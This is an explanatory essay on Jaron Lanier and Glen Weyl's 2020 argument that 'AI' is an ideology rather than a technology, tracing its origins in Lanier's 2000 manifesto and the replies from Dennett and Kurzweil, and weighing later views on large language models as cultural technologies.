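# Lanier and Weyl's argument that AI is an ideology, not a technology

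## What did Lanier and Weyl claim in 2020?

In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, published in WIRED on 15 March 2020, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl argue that "artificial intelligence" is more a belief about machines than a kind of machine. The belief is that technologies designed by a small technical elite can and should become independent of people and eventually replace much of humanity. Lanier and Weyl argue that this belief leads people to overlook the human work inside AI systems and pushes wealth and power toward the few who run them.

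### The authors and the occasion

Lanier founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual reality products, in the early 1980s, and has since written popular books on the philosophy and economics of technology. Microsoft's biographical page *Jaron Lanier* lists him as Prime Unifying Scientist in the company's Office of the Chief Technology Officer. Weyl co-wrote *Radical Markets* and founded the RadicalxChange Foundation. In 2020 he worked in the same Microsoft office as a political economist and social technologist, according to a podcast interview six months after the essay came out (Moral Imagination, 2020). Microsoft's *E. Glen Weyl* now lists him as the leader of a research group there, the Plural Technology Collaboratory.

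Neither man writes on Microsoft's behalf. On his website, Lanier mentions "the need to keep my thoughts separate from Microsoft" when he writes about technology. The separation matters because Microsoft was already a large investor in OpenAI, one of the companies whose ambitions the two men criticise.

Lanier and Weyl were responding to a worry about China shared by many people in technology and foreign policy. The argument was roughly that AI needs ever more data, and that liberal democracies limit what companies and governments may collect, while China does not. The Chinese state can also direct resources centrally. On this view, whichever power first reaches superhuman intelligence will probably dominate the other, so the West must give up privacy to compete.

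Lanier and Weyl grant that the conclusion is hard to resist once one accepts the story. They object to an assumption shared by both sides of the privacy debate, that "AI" is a definite thing that a country can be first to reach. They suggest that the West's real weakness may be the idea of AI.

### What the words mean

In ordinary use, artificial intelligence (AI) means software that does tasks people think require intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Expert definitions are about as loose. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines AI as "non-biological intelligence" and intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals".

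Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Writers set different thresholds for each. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require only that AGI match the median person on most cognitive tasks. They require a superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything, and they suggest picturing tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

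More evidence about what machines can do may not settle the matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early model in 2023, other researchers largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. The terms are changing too. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, increasingly speaks of superintelligence as the goal, and that Microsoft has proposed a "Humanist Superintelligence" meant to work "in service of people".

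In 2020, Lanier and Weyl criticized the idea of machines that become autonomous and take people's place. They wrote "AI", but most writers now discuss this idea under the headings of AGI and superintelligence. They did not deny that translation software or chatbots work, though a reader today could easily think so. Even when Lanier (2023) wrote in *Oy, AI* that "there is no AI", he went on to say that what exists instead is a new sort of social collaboration by computer.

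The following year, Weyl and six co-authors defined their target more precisely in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). They criticise a vision of autonomous machine intelligence that would match and then surpass people, both at particular tasks and in generality. They considered making AGI their target but decided against it for two reasons. The term describes an end state, while they wanted to criticise what companies were doing and funding at the time. Many of them also thought the end state was too poorly defined to oppose, and feared that arguing against it would make it seem more solid than it is.

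An ideology is a shared set of beliefs and values that guides action and may serve some group's interests. Academic critics of technology use the word in a closely related sense. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) uses "computational ideology" to mean the tendency to see computation as an independent force that shapes social life, when it is infrastructure that people built.

Calling a belief ideological does not by itself show that it is false. A mill owner in 1800 who believed steam would replace muscle stood to gain from the belief, but was right. So the essay's title is not enough, and Lanier and Weyl have to show separately that the belief is mistaken or harmful.

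### The five claims

The essay is short and moves quickly from one point to another, and its authors do not number their points. Five claims are worth pulling apart, since evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for the next:

1. The term "AI" names no specific technology.
2. The systems that go by the name run on human work, which the name makes hard to see.
3. The replacement of people by such systems is a "mirage".
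4. Belief in that replacement concentrates wealth and power, and it resembles the ideas behind central planning.
5. A better course exists: paying people for data work, building tools for collaboration, and learning from Taiwan's civic technology.

Lanier and Weyl support their claim about the name by comparing "AI" with "nanotechnology." Nanotechnology is defined by an objective measure, physical scale, whereas AI is defined by which tasks we regard as intelligent, and our opinion on that changes. For example, by 2020 people routinely used "AI" for the software that decorates or transforms faces on social media, which engineers had called image processing fifteen years earlier. Lanier and Weyl attribute this partly to marketing, because software sells better when it seems magical. If the term is more than marketing, they think it is one of several philosophies of computing that a person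 might adopt.

Lanier explained the choice between such philosophies in a December 2025 podcast episode, Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, in which he and Weyl looked back on the essay. He compared a system such as ChatGPT to a picture that can be seen as either two vases or a lamp. One can see the system as a thing in its own right or as many connections that include people, rather like Wikipedia with statistics added. He did not think either view was absolutely true, but he recommended seeing the people because doing so has better effects, including better prompts and less despair among students who expect to become obsolete. This position is much milder than the essay's title. An experiment could refute a prediction that machines will not replace people, but it could not refute a choice between two equally accurate descriptions.

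Lanier and Weyl illustrate their claim about human work with a hypothetical program that tells cats from dogs. People first had to take many photographs and label each one "cat" or "dog". In a process called supervised learning, the program guesses the label, compares its guess with the correct one, and adjusts its internal numbers to make later guesses more accurate. Lanier and Weyl would say that people, by contributing examples, have rigorously defined for the first time how cats and dogs differ in appearance. They prefer this description to saying that a machine has learned to see.

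They also ask who gets paid for such contributions. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, they argue that people in China knew about the workers who label data, and companies paid these workers, so some of the value reached people outside the technical elite. In the West, people mostly supplied their data in exchange for free online services, and nobody counted this as work. Search companies with enormous valuations relied on Wikipedia, which volunteers write, for much of the value of their results. Lanier and Weyl argue that China's advantage in the AI race came less from surveillance than from a large workforce labelling data, and that privacy law does not stop a democracy from employing people to do the same.

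Lanier and Weyl justify "mirage", the boldest word in the essay, by arguing that training without human data works only for narrow problems. Go is one example. A program can improve at Go by playing against itself because the rules define what counts as a win. For tasks such as teaching a lesson or comforting a patient, no rules define success, so a program has to get its standard from people somehow.

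Two philosophical points underlie this technical one. A humanist may hold that people have a special place in the world and are the source of any value machines have. A pluralist may hold that no intelligence, human or mechanical, is truly autonomous, because other people supply the context that gives any achievement its meaning.

Engineers sometimes tell Lanier that they already have all the data they need for a superintelligence. He later replied on Beauty at Work that this assumes people will stop inventing. If people keep creating things that nobody has foreseen, their work will be new data that lets models do more. This is a reason to expect that human contributions will keep some value, but it doesn't establish how much, or how many people could make a living from them.

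The essay doesn't define exactly what it would mean for AI to replace people. The closest definition comes from the other side of the argument. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence by "human obsolescence", under which a system would qualify if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of people. They reject this definition, partly because it sets the bar so high. They also observe that even if people could add nothing to such a system's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it toward results that people find worthwhile. A humanist in Lanier and Weyl's sense could agree, though this would be little comfort to someone who had lost their job.

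Lanier and Weyl's claim about wealth and power is partly economic and partly political. Their economic argument is that if people's contributions do not count as work, a small group of technologists and investors can collect the rewards of a very widely shared effort. They also argue that investors who believe AI is the future will fund more automation instead of companies that use networks to help people provide services.

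In the political half of their argument, Lanier and Weyl compare belief in AI to technocracy, meaning rule or design by experts whose work the public cannot readily inspect or change, and to centrally planned forms of socialism. In each case, a small group of experts builds a system meant to replace everyone else's judgment. They find it unsurprising that the Chinese Communist Party welcomes this idea, but odd that Western technology leaders do. Weyl drew the same connection in his conversation with Moral Imagination, which covered central planning, Communist China and technocracy.

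In 2020 this was a resemblance between ideas without much of a mechanism, which Siddarth and colleagues later supplied. They argue that if engineers judge a machine by how well it does without people, they have a reason to put as many resources as possible into the machine and to involve as few people as possible in making it. Very few people then end up controlling the capital, whether or not anyone intended it. Their example is the $1 billion that Microsoft invested through OpenAI in a single year, when OpenAI had about 150 employees. They estimate that this was roughly the same amount per employee as Soviet investment in 1975 divided by the staff of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. The comparison is striking but limited, because Gosplan planned an entire economy and OpenAI was spending a minute fraction of one.

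As a better course, Lanier and Weyl want companies to acknowledge data work openly and pay for it, an idea they had already developed as "data dignity." They expect that workers who understand the systems they supply with data will improve those systems, and cite the Toyota factories of the 1970s and 1980s, where workers' knowledge of the production process helped raise productivity. They also want more investment in software that people use to work together.

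Their example is Taiwan, in particular the work of Audrey Tang, a programmer who was then the island's digital minister. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that citizens there had formed a data cooperative, which gave them more control over how their data was used. Five days after the WIRED essay, they published a second article, in *Foreign Affairs*, on how this kind of civic technology could help stop a pandemic. The WIRED essay ends with a warning that for a dystopia of automation to triumph, it is enough "that liberal democracy accept it as inevitable".

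### How the claims depend on one another

Even if "AI" names nothing in particular and every system under the label rests on human examples, those systems could still replace people. In an earlier essay, *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier complained that translators contribute to the text that translation programs depend on, and so to the fortunes of whoever runs the computers. The complaint is fair, but nobody would make a fortune from such a program if it could not do some of the work that people used to pay translators for. A system can therefore use people's work to replace those same people.

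Lanier and Weyl could reply that the mirage they describe is the replacement of much of humanity, and that a program may take over some translators' jobs without coming anywhere near that. Languages also change, so a program that stopped receiving new translations would fall behind. But this reply assumes that the need for new human contributions will not run out, or shrink until a handful of people can meet it. The mirage claim depends on that assumption, which is not part of the claim about hidden work. Showing how much labour went into past systems is not enough to establish it.

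The word "ideology" depends on the same claim. Lanier and Weyl describe a belief that machines *can* and *should* replace people, which combines a prediction with a value judgment. If the prediction is hopeless, we need to explain why clever and well-funded people keep making it, and their interests and culture are natural places to look. If the prediction is sound, they may believe it simply because the evidence supports it. One could still call the value judgment an ideology and object to it strongly, but "AI is an ideology, not a technology" would be a misleading way to put the objection, because the technology would exist and the dispute would be about what to do with it.

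The claim about power is more robust, because it could hold whether or not machines can replace people. Investors who believe in replacement will fund it even if it never arrives, so the belief could concentrate wealth even if it is false. If the belief is true, the concentration might well be worse, because the owners of the machines would need fewer people's cooperation. Part of the analogy with central planning does weaken if replacement is possible. A standard criticism of the planners is that they could not gather or use the knowledge scattered among millions of people. That criticism would not apply to a machine that could do so, though critics could still object that nobody had elected its owners.

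The parts of the remedy also depend on different assumptions. Paying people for data makes sense as a broad source of income only as long as AI systems keep needing data from people. Taiwan's methods of public consultation and its civic software would be worth having whatever machines become able to do.

### Made from human data, acting without a human

Much of the disagreement over the essay comes from confusing two properties that a system can have. Dependence on human data means that people supplied the examples, judgments or feedback used to make the system. Autonomous action means that the system, once someone has started it, pursues a task over many steps without a person choosing each one.

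AI agents have both properties. The language model in an agent learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, yet the agent may take a hundred steps in a row that no person chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build agents by connecting a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent makes and carries out a plan with much less help or oversight than earlier systems needed. The report's example, Manus, can search the web, develop software and make purchases online.

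Autonomy of this kind comes in degrees. The scales collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) run from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control, and nobody yet operates a system at the top. It also separates autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs on tests. An agent may work unsupervised for hours and do the job badly, and a very capable model may do nothing until asked a question.

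Lanier and Weyl write of technologies becoming "autonomous" from people, which could mean either that they were developed without people's contributions or that they can operate without people. Their evidence, the labelled photographs and the unpaid contributors, is about how the technologies were developed. The fear and the hope that AI will replace people are mostly about whether it can operate without them. An employer deciding whether to keep a bookkeeper will want to know whether the software can do the books unattended, and is unlikely to ask whose ledgers it learned from.

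The pluralist objection has the same problem. If no intelligence is truly autonomous, then no human is either, since everyone learned to speak and work from other people. A new employee who learned everything from former teachers can still take over someone else's job. To show that a machine could not, Lanier and Weyl would have to identify something that it still needs from people while it works.

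## Where did the argument come from, and how was its first version answered?

Lanier had been calling AI a belief system for twenty years before the WIRED essay, but his early reasons did not concern people's data. In 2000 he doubted that machines would overtake people, since people were so bad at writing software. By 2014 he was arguing that the machines seemed independent only because nobody mentioned the people whose work went into them. Events since then have weakened his 2000 argument much more than his 2014 one.

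### "One Half a Manifesto"

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a set of beliefs that he found among his own friends and colleagues and called "cybernetic totalism". The essay appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists publish essays and answer one another. Cybernetics began as the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does. Lanier admired it, and objected only to people who treated it as the one way of understanding anything. Their beliefs, as he listed them, were roughly these:

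1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is a side effect of no importance.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's Law, the trend by which computing becomes about twice as fast for the same price every year and a half, will make information systems better as well as faster.
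6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020. Human life after that will be impossible, or unlike anything we can now know.

The prediction at the end of the list is an early version of today's talk of superintelligence. Lanier thought it followed from the rest of the outlook, but that people could reject it without settling the philosophical questions. In his view, its supporters had confused real computers, which crash, with the ideal computers of theory.

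In discussing the idea that people are only patterns, Lanier wrote that AI is "better understood as a belief system instead of a technology", which is nearly the title of the essay he and Weyl published in 2020. He reached this view through the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. Turing took a judge's failure to mean that the program had risen to the level of a person, but Lanier pointed out that the person might have sunk instead. He gave the example of Americans who borrowed money they did not need because crude programs gave them better credit ratings for it. In his view, they were making themselves stupid to make the software seem smart. He also thought that people who believe in AI are more willing to put up with bad software, and complained that no Microsoft engineer he met could fully turn off the features of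 Word on his computer that guess what the user meant to type.

The credit example is a good one, and people do sometimes lower their standards to suit a machine. But Lanier could use the argument to explain away almost any success. He expected a program to win the annual Turing test contest in the coming years, and he had already decided that a win would not show the program to be intelligent. His explanation works less well where no human judge is involved. A program that has to calculate the right answer does no better when its user becomes less demanding.

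Lanier doubted a takeover mainly because of the state of software. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but needed all night. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, and for most problems, doubling the amount of data much more than doubles the work. Large programs also accumulate old code that newer parts have to work around. Worst of all, software is brittle. It "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics" because a small error can make it fail completely.

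Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that software would overcome these difficulties itself. A neural network, a program that adjusts itself to examples, might grow until it could rewrite its own operating system, they thought. Lanier answered that in every known case, things that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. If the next fifty years of software resembled the last fifty, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone works at keeping the computers running, rather than computers that become superintelligent engineers. He claimed only that faster hardware would not be enough without some unforeseen intellectual achievement.

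The manifesto already contains some of the politics of the WIRED essay. Lanier wrote that there is no difference between machine autonomy and "the abdication of human responsibility", and he feared an enormous gap between the very rich and everyone else. He thought computers had made markets so efficient that people could accumulate fortunes in months, and that biotechnology might then let the richest buy longer lives and genetically improved children. He did not yet attribute such fortunes to the use of other people's data without payment.

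### Dennett's answer

Lanier had named the philosopher Daniel Dennett as one of the thinkers whose worldview led toward the computer cataclysm. He had also joked that certain professional philosophers were the only people one could prove to have no inner experience. Dennett replied briefly on Edge, telling Lanier to "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to." Jacques Du Pasquier (2002) quoted the line in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, a mailing-list post. By Du Pasquier's account, Dennett also called it a foolish fantasy to expect physical immortality soon through cell repair, so he rejected at least some of the futurism that Lanier had traced to his ideas.

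Dennett did have a serious question about whether the cybernetic totalists were hopelessly wrong, so that their dream was impossible, or dangerous to follow because they might succeed. Willard McCarty (2000) passed it on to an academic discussion group in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. Dennett had noticed the same tension in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He thought Lanier was best read as saying both that the totalists are wrong about what they will create and that, if we take them seriously, we will create something else that is evil. He also warned Lanier that the message would attract admirers who understood almost nothing about the technology, as Weizenbaum's had.

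This is a generous reading of such an impatient reply, and it fits the WIRED essay, which describes a harmful belief in a mirage, even better than it fits the manifesto. But a critic who takes this view has to say what the harm is and how the belief causes it. Much of the harm Lanier described in 2000 was annoying software, which is too minor to call evil.

The historian George Dyson made a different objection in the same discussion. In the passage that McCarty quoted, Dyson welcomed bad code because it was pushing engineers toward methods that tolerate errors, as living cells do. Lanier had treated brittleness as a reason to expect little from computers, but Dyson expected it to lead people to another way of programming them.

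### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on pattern recognition, gave the fullest answer. Lanier had singled out his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The two spoke back to back at an event in Atlanta, where Kurzweil showed slide after slide of exponential growth. Lanier then added *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) to his manifesto. He suspected Kurzweil of choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. Lanier argued that a pessimist could just as easily draw a line from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was ending. He also pointed out that dinosaurs had once grown larger and larger, but not without limit.

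Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that Lanier had misunderstood what kind of curve this was. Any single technology follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then very fast, and then levels off as engineers exhaust its possibilities. As it nears its limit, the pressure to find a replacement grows. For instance, when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, they turned to transistors, which work on a different principle. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in a century of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. A series of S-curves, each starting where the last one slows, can add up to a continuing exponential. Kurzweil also rejected the comparison with dinosaurs, because cheaper computing is always an advantage and a bigger body does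 not always help an animal.

This explains how growth can outlast any one technology, but it does not guarantee that a replacement will always be found in time. It also leaves open how much growth a thinking machine would need. As Lanier wrote in 2014, people who know they are accelerating cannot conclude that they will arrive soon unless they know how far they have to go.

Kurzweil also thought Lanier suffered from what a colleague, Lucas Hendrich, called "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of engineers absorbed in today's difficulties to underestimate where their field is heading. His example was the plan, announced in 1985, to read the entire human genome in fifteen years. Biochemists who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it thought this absurd. At a constant rate they would have needed 10,000 years, but if their output had doubled every year, they would have finished in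 the fourteenth year.

Kurzweil offered his own figures on software. In 1985, a speech recognition program cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and could follow it. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and that the computing power available for a given price doubled about every year. Over thirty years, those rates would make programmers 32 times as productive and hardware about a billion times better value. Kurzweil's own estimates therefore support Lanier's claim of a gap between hardware and software more than Kurzweil admitted.

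Kurzweil proposed to close the gap by copying the brain, a design that already worked. The brain has several hundred regions, each with its own types of neurons and patterns of connection, and he expected scientists to have detailed models of all of them within thirty years. Engineers could then use the brain's methods in machines. As an example, he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. When Watts's software processed the sound first, a speech recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not do.

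Kurzweil also did not think that the program for a mind had to be enormous. By his estimate, the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information after removing repetitions, which was less than Microsoft Word. The connections in an adult brain contain about a million times as much information as the genome. The rest must arise as the brain organises itself, partly at random and partly in response to the world. Kurzweil argued that software could do the same through neural networks and other methods that let a system become more complex without becoming more brittle.

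Kurzweil also corrected the dates Lanier had attributed to him. He expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. He thought machine intelligence would come to dominate biological intelligence perhaps in 2040 or 2050.

Kurzweil also complained, as AI researchers still do, that once a machine can do something, people stop calling it AI and see it as just a useful technique. "AI is inherently the set of problems we have not ...", he wrote, so sceptics can always say that it has fallen short. Lanier and Weyl also objected to the shifting label in 2020, but they thought it gave marketers credit they had not earned, whereas Kurzweil thought it denied AI researchers credit they deserved. Both complaints can be right, since people drop the label from some familiar software and add it to other software that they want to sell.

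Lanier and Kurzweil disagreed less about consciousness than one might expect. Lanier said he ultimately relied on faith when he refused to count computers among the beings that deserve empathy. Kurzweil accused him of simply assuming that a machine could not be as conscious as a brain, but agreed that no measurement could settle the question. They could still argue about what machines would be able to do without settling it.

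### Translators and priests

Lanier's first book, *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), took the comparison with religion further. In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt published by Zócalo Public Square, he likens the singularity, when ever-improving machines take over the Earth, to the Rapture, when some American evangelicals expect God to take the virtuous up to heaven. People who think either event is near have less reason to fix the problems of this life, and programmers may stop designing technology to serve people. He adds that the living could never verify either event. That is true of the singularity if the machines kill everyone in an instant, but people would live to see a gradual takeover.

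Four years later the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that AI could threaten human existence, and Lanier responded in *The Myth Of AI*. He thought that people who feared a takeover and people who welcomed it made the same mistake of treating a collection of useful techniques as a new creature that would come to rule the world. He didn't object to the techniques themselves. He had been chief scientist of a face recognition company that Google bought, and he said he loved the work. He also used a thought experiment about assassination drones to argue that it hardly matters whether an AI is directing them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote a reply.

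According to Lanier, the mythology led researchers to promise too much, so every few years disappointed investors withdrew and careers ended. It also led people to trust recommendations they could not check. Netflix's suggestions, he said, distracted viewers from how few films it had to stream. Once most people have grown up choosing from what such systems offer, their choices no longer show what they would otherwise have wanted.

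The example of the translators is more important for the later argument. For about three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate between two languages using two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by collecting a vast number of real translations, matching them phrase by phrase, and using the matches to translate new documents. Lanier stressed that the collecting never stops. News and slang change daily, so companies gather new examples every day from millions of translators, who do not know about it and receive nothing for it.

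Lanier reported that translators were meanwhile facing a severe decline in pay and prospects. He rejected the common comparison with makers of buggy whips, who lost their trade when cars replaced carriages, because the software still needed translators. He also argued that free online services don't adequately compensate translators. A musician who lives from one performance to the next earns nothing on the day a child falls ill, and a free search engine can't replace the wages, savings and property that exist partly to get people through such days.

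Lanier also used religion to explain how people come to accept such an arrangement. In the past, he argued, people often gave up power to serve a god when they were really serving its priests. Now the owners of the largest computers can say that translators are "helping the AI", when the translators are making the owners rich. This describes well how a belief can hide who benefits, though translation software, unlike the gods in Lanier's comparison, does visible work for anyone who asks. People who reject AI can also be accused of religion. Colin Hales, whose message Du Pasquier was answering in 2002, wrote that he thought it was religion to hope that AI could not exist.

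By the end of the decade Lanier had an ally in Weyl, who published his own essay against technocracy in 2019. Weyl called Lanier "one of his heroes" when they appeared together at a blockchain conference, according to the online essay *It's like poetry, they rhyme*.

### How the forecasts turned out

Kurzweil was right on the largest question. Computers can now hold a conversation on almost any subject and write working software from a description in ordinary language. Nothing in the fifty years of disappointing software that Lanier cited suggested this was coming, and Kurzweil's diagnosis of "engineer's pessimism" seems fair. Kurzweil also named the right family of methods, neural networks, which include today's language models. Lanier correctly saw that software required perfection in a statistical world, but he did not expect statistical software to solve that problem so well.

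Kurzweil was wrong about where the machines would get their abilities. His thirty years for modelling the brain run until 2031, so scientists may yet produce the models he promised, but companies built language models without them. Their networks are loosely based on neurons and copy very little else from the several hundred brain regions he wanted to copy. The companies trained the networks to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, then refined them using people's judgments of their answers. This is much closer to how Lanier's translation programs worked, except that the networks learned from the writing of millions of people instead of from translations.

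Kurzweil explained better than Lanier how a simple program could become capable, and his point about the genome helps explain why the method worked. A short program can produce something very complicated if it has a rich enough world to learn from. For language models, that world consisted mostly of things people had written, and Lanier had the better account of whose work they would learn from.

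Lanier deserves less credit for foresight than this may suggest. His 2014 account described software that already existed, and he used it to argue that AI was a "fake thing", which suggests he did not expect the method to produce far more capable machines soon. He was right that the method depends on people, but wrong to infer that its results would stay modest.

Kurzweil's plan would have depended on people too, because a model of the human brain has to come from human brains. But it might have needed only a few volunteers in a scanner, and a company could easily have paid them. Language models instead needed writing from a large part of the literate world, and hardly any of those writers knew they were contributing.

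## Does "artificial intelligence" name a technology or a way of describing one?

Lanier and Weyl are right that "artificial intelligence" is too loose a term to name one technology. But some of the machines it covers, most obviously large language models, are specific enough to study. Since 2020 Lanier has argued less about the name than about how to describe these models. He holds that one can see any of them as a new kind of entity or as a collaboration among the people whose work it draws on. Each description explains things that the other leaves out.

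### Names for tasks and names for things

Lanier and Weyl are right to contrast AI with nanotechnology. Researchers can use a microscope to check whether a particle is smaller than 100 nanometres, the usual upper limit for nanotechnology, but they have no instrument for checking whether a task requires intelligence.

The contrast with nanotechnology is still not enough to support Lanier and Weyl's conclusion. The 100-nanometre limit is a convention, and it puts some sunscreens in the same class as computer chips, though the two share little except small parts. Many useful words also classify things by what they do. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and cargo ships, and a law about vehicles can still make sense. The danger of such a word is that people reason from one member of the class to another. Someone who hears that AI has beaten a champion at Go may be readier to trust AI to pick out criminals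 from photographs, though the two programs may have almost nothing in common.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. They wanted one name for work on programming languages, neural networks and self-improving machines, and they wanted to keep their distance from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Today people apply the term to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, transcribe speech, recommend films or supposedly detect criminals by their faces. Bender argues that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. She thinks the single name is part of the sales pitch, because one system that did all of this would seem to learn as flexibly as a person.

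Bender does accept AI as the name of a research field, with its own conferences and journals. The field's history gives her some support, since researchers evidently did not need the name to do their work. Critical reports led governments to cut funding in the United States after 1966 and in Britain after 1973. In such periods researchers kept working on practical problems such as speech and planning, often without calling the work AI.

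Bender's point about separate systems fits most of her examples, but it does not fit language models well. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and work on an open problem in mathematics. Bender distinguishes a learning method that engineers can apply to many kinds of data, producing a specialised system each time, from a system that could learn as flexibly as people do. A single model that does many jobs is more general than a specialised system, even if it learns less flexibly than people do.

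She also warns that discussions of AI risk becoming incoherent unless writers define the term. A definition helps only if it is narrow enough. *What Do Technology and Artificial Intelligence Mean Today?* (Hawley and Kruger, 2021) applies the term chiefly to algorithms, a category broad enough to include long division.

### A narrower name

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues ask what kind of thing a large model is, rather than what AI as a whole is. They put large models in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

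The comparison with markets is less obvious. A price sums up what many buyers and sellers know and want. It leaves out nearly all the detail, but a baker can act on the price of flour without understanding the world's wheat harvest. Farrell and his colleagues think a large model does something similar with culture by compressing an enormous body of human writing, imperfectly, into a form that people can search and rework. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

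Bender thinks the name "AI" refers to nothing coherent, whereas Farrell and colleagues think large models are a coherent technology that people have put in the wrong category. If they are right, the "not a technology" half of the WIRED title is wrong. They compare large models to print and markets, which helped transform whole societies, and argue that this comparison makes the models look potentially more important.

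They also argue that large models are not intelligent agents and that more data and computing power will not make them so. They define an agent as something that perceives a changing world, builds and revises its own picture of it, and comes up with new goals. They grant that an artificial system could in principle do this, since human brains do, but in March 2025 they judged all existing attempts to be very far from it.

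The claim that AI systems are not agents needs separate support, because a system made from human data may still act on its own. Experiments, rather than the comparison with print, are needed to determine whether a machine built on a large model can be an agent in Lanier and Weyl's sense.

### Lanier's two descriptions

Lanier presented his own version of the argument in "There Is No A.I.," an April 2023 essay in *The New Yorker*. In a talk about the essay, *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he proposed emphasizing the people who contribute to a model and explaining what it does by asking which of their contributions influenced it most.

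His plainest statement of the argument is a short essay, USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*. He calls the two ways of thinking "equivalent from a strict technical point of view" and explains how an image generator works. Engineers first find that they can use statistics to distinguish pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. They then train a very large network to recognise almost everything people have put online, using the text beside each picture as a clue to what it shows. Finally, they run the process in reverse. The program starts with random specks, makes random changes, and keeps the ones that bring the picture closer to what the user asked for.

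A user might ask a program for a picture of a cat that plays a mandolin while using a parachute. The picture has to pass as a cat, a mandolin and a parachute at once, so the program must find a way to fit the paws to the instrument. Lanier concludes that people made the data and the model found hidden correspondences in their work. But he also says that the process often solves new problems, and perhaps no contributor had ever worked out how a cat would hold a mandolin. The contributors supplied all the program's information about cats and mandolins, but the program combined it later, without them.

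Lanier defends his description mainly by its effects. In an interview with UnHerd soon after the *New Yorker* essay, he called it "equally valid, but actionable". When a chatbot behaves strangely, he would like engineers to be able to report that it was imitating a particular soap opera or piece of fan fiction. He also compared AI with the flight software on the Boeing 737 Max. He blamed the two fatal crashes more on how Boeing sold and documented the software and trained pilots to use it than on what the software was for. The interviewer wondered whether his way of talking was merely comforting. Lanier thought it was the opposite, because it gives engineers and regulators a great deal to do, while people who stand in awe of a new being can excuse themselves from that work.

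Lanier was still making this argument in 2026 on StarTalk, Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast. Pangambam (2026) published a transcript that May, titled *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*. According to Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, Lanier again compared a language model to Wikipedia, but said its contributions were far less voluntary and its contributors much harder to see. He also said that anyone who opened what engineers call the black box of a model would find people inside.

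In "Oy, AI", Lanier complained that Wikipedia hides its contributors behind a single voice, as if there were only one truth. He wanted AI systems to work more like the Talmud, in which generations of commentators argue on the same page and the layout shows who is speaking.

The Wikipedia comparison explains where a language model's material came from better than it explains what the model does with that material. Wikipedia editors decide what to write, but a language model generates sentences that no contributor wrote, in reply to questions that no contributor saw.

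Lanier also draws conclusions that a choice between equivalent descriptions cannot support. In his essay for USC Annenberg, he goes straight from calling AI a collaboration to stating that "It is not here to replace people." Similarly, he told UnHerd that nothing inside these models represents ideas. That may be true, but it is a factual claim about the models, and he needs evidence for it whichever description he prefers.

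### A 15,000-page proof, described twice

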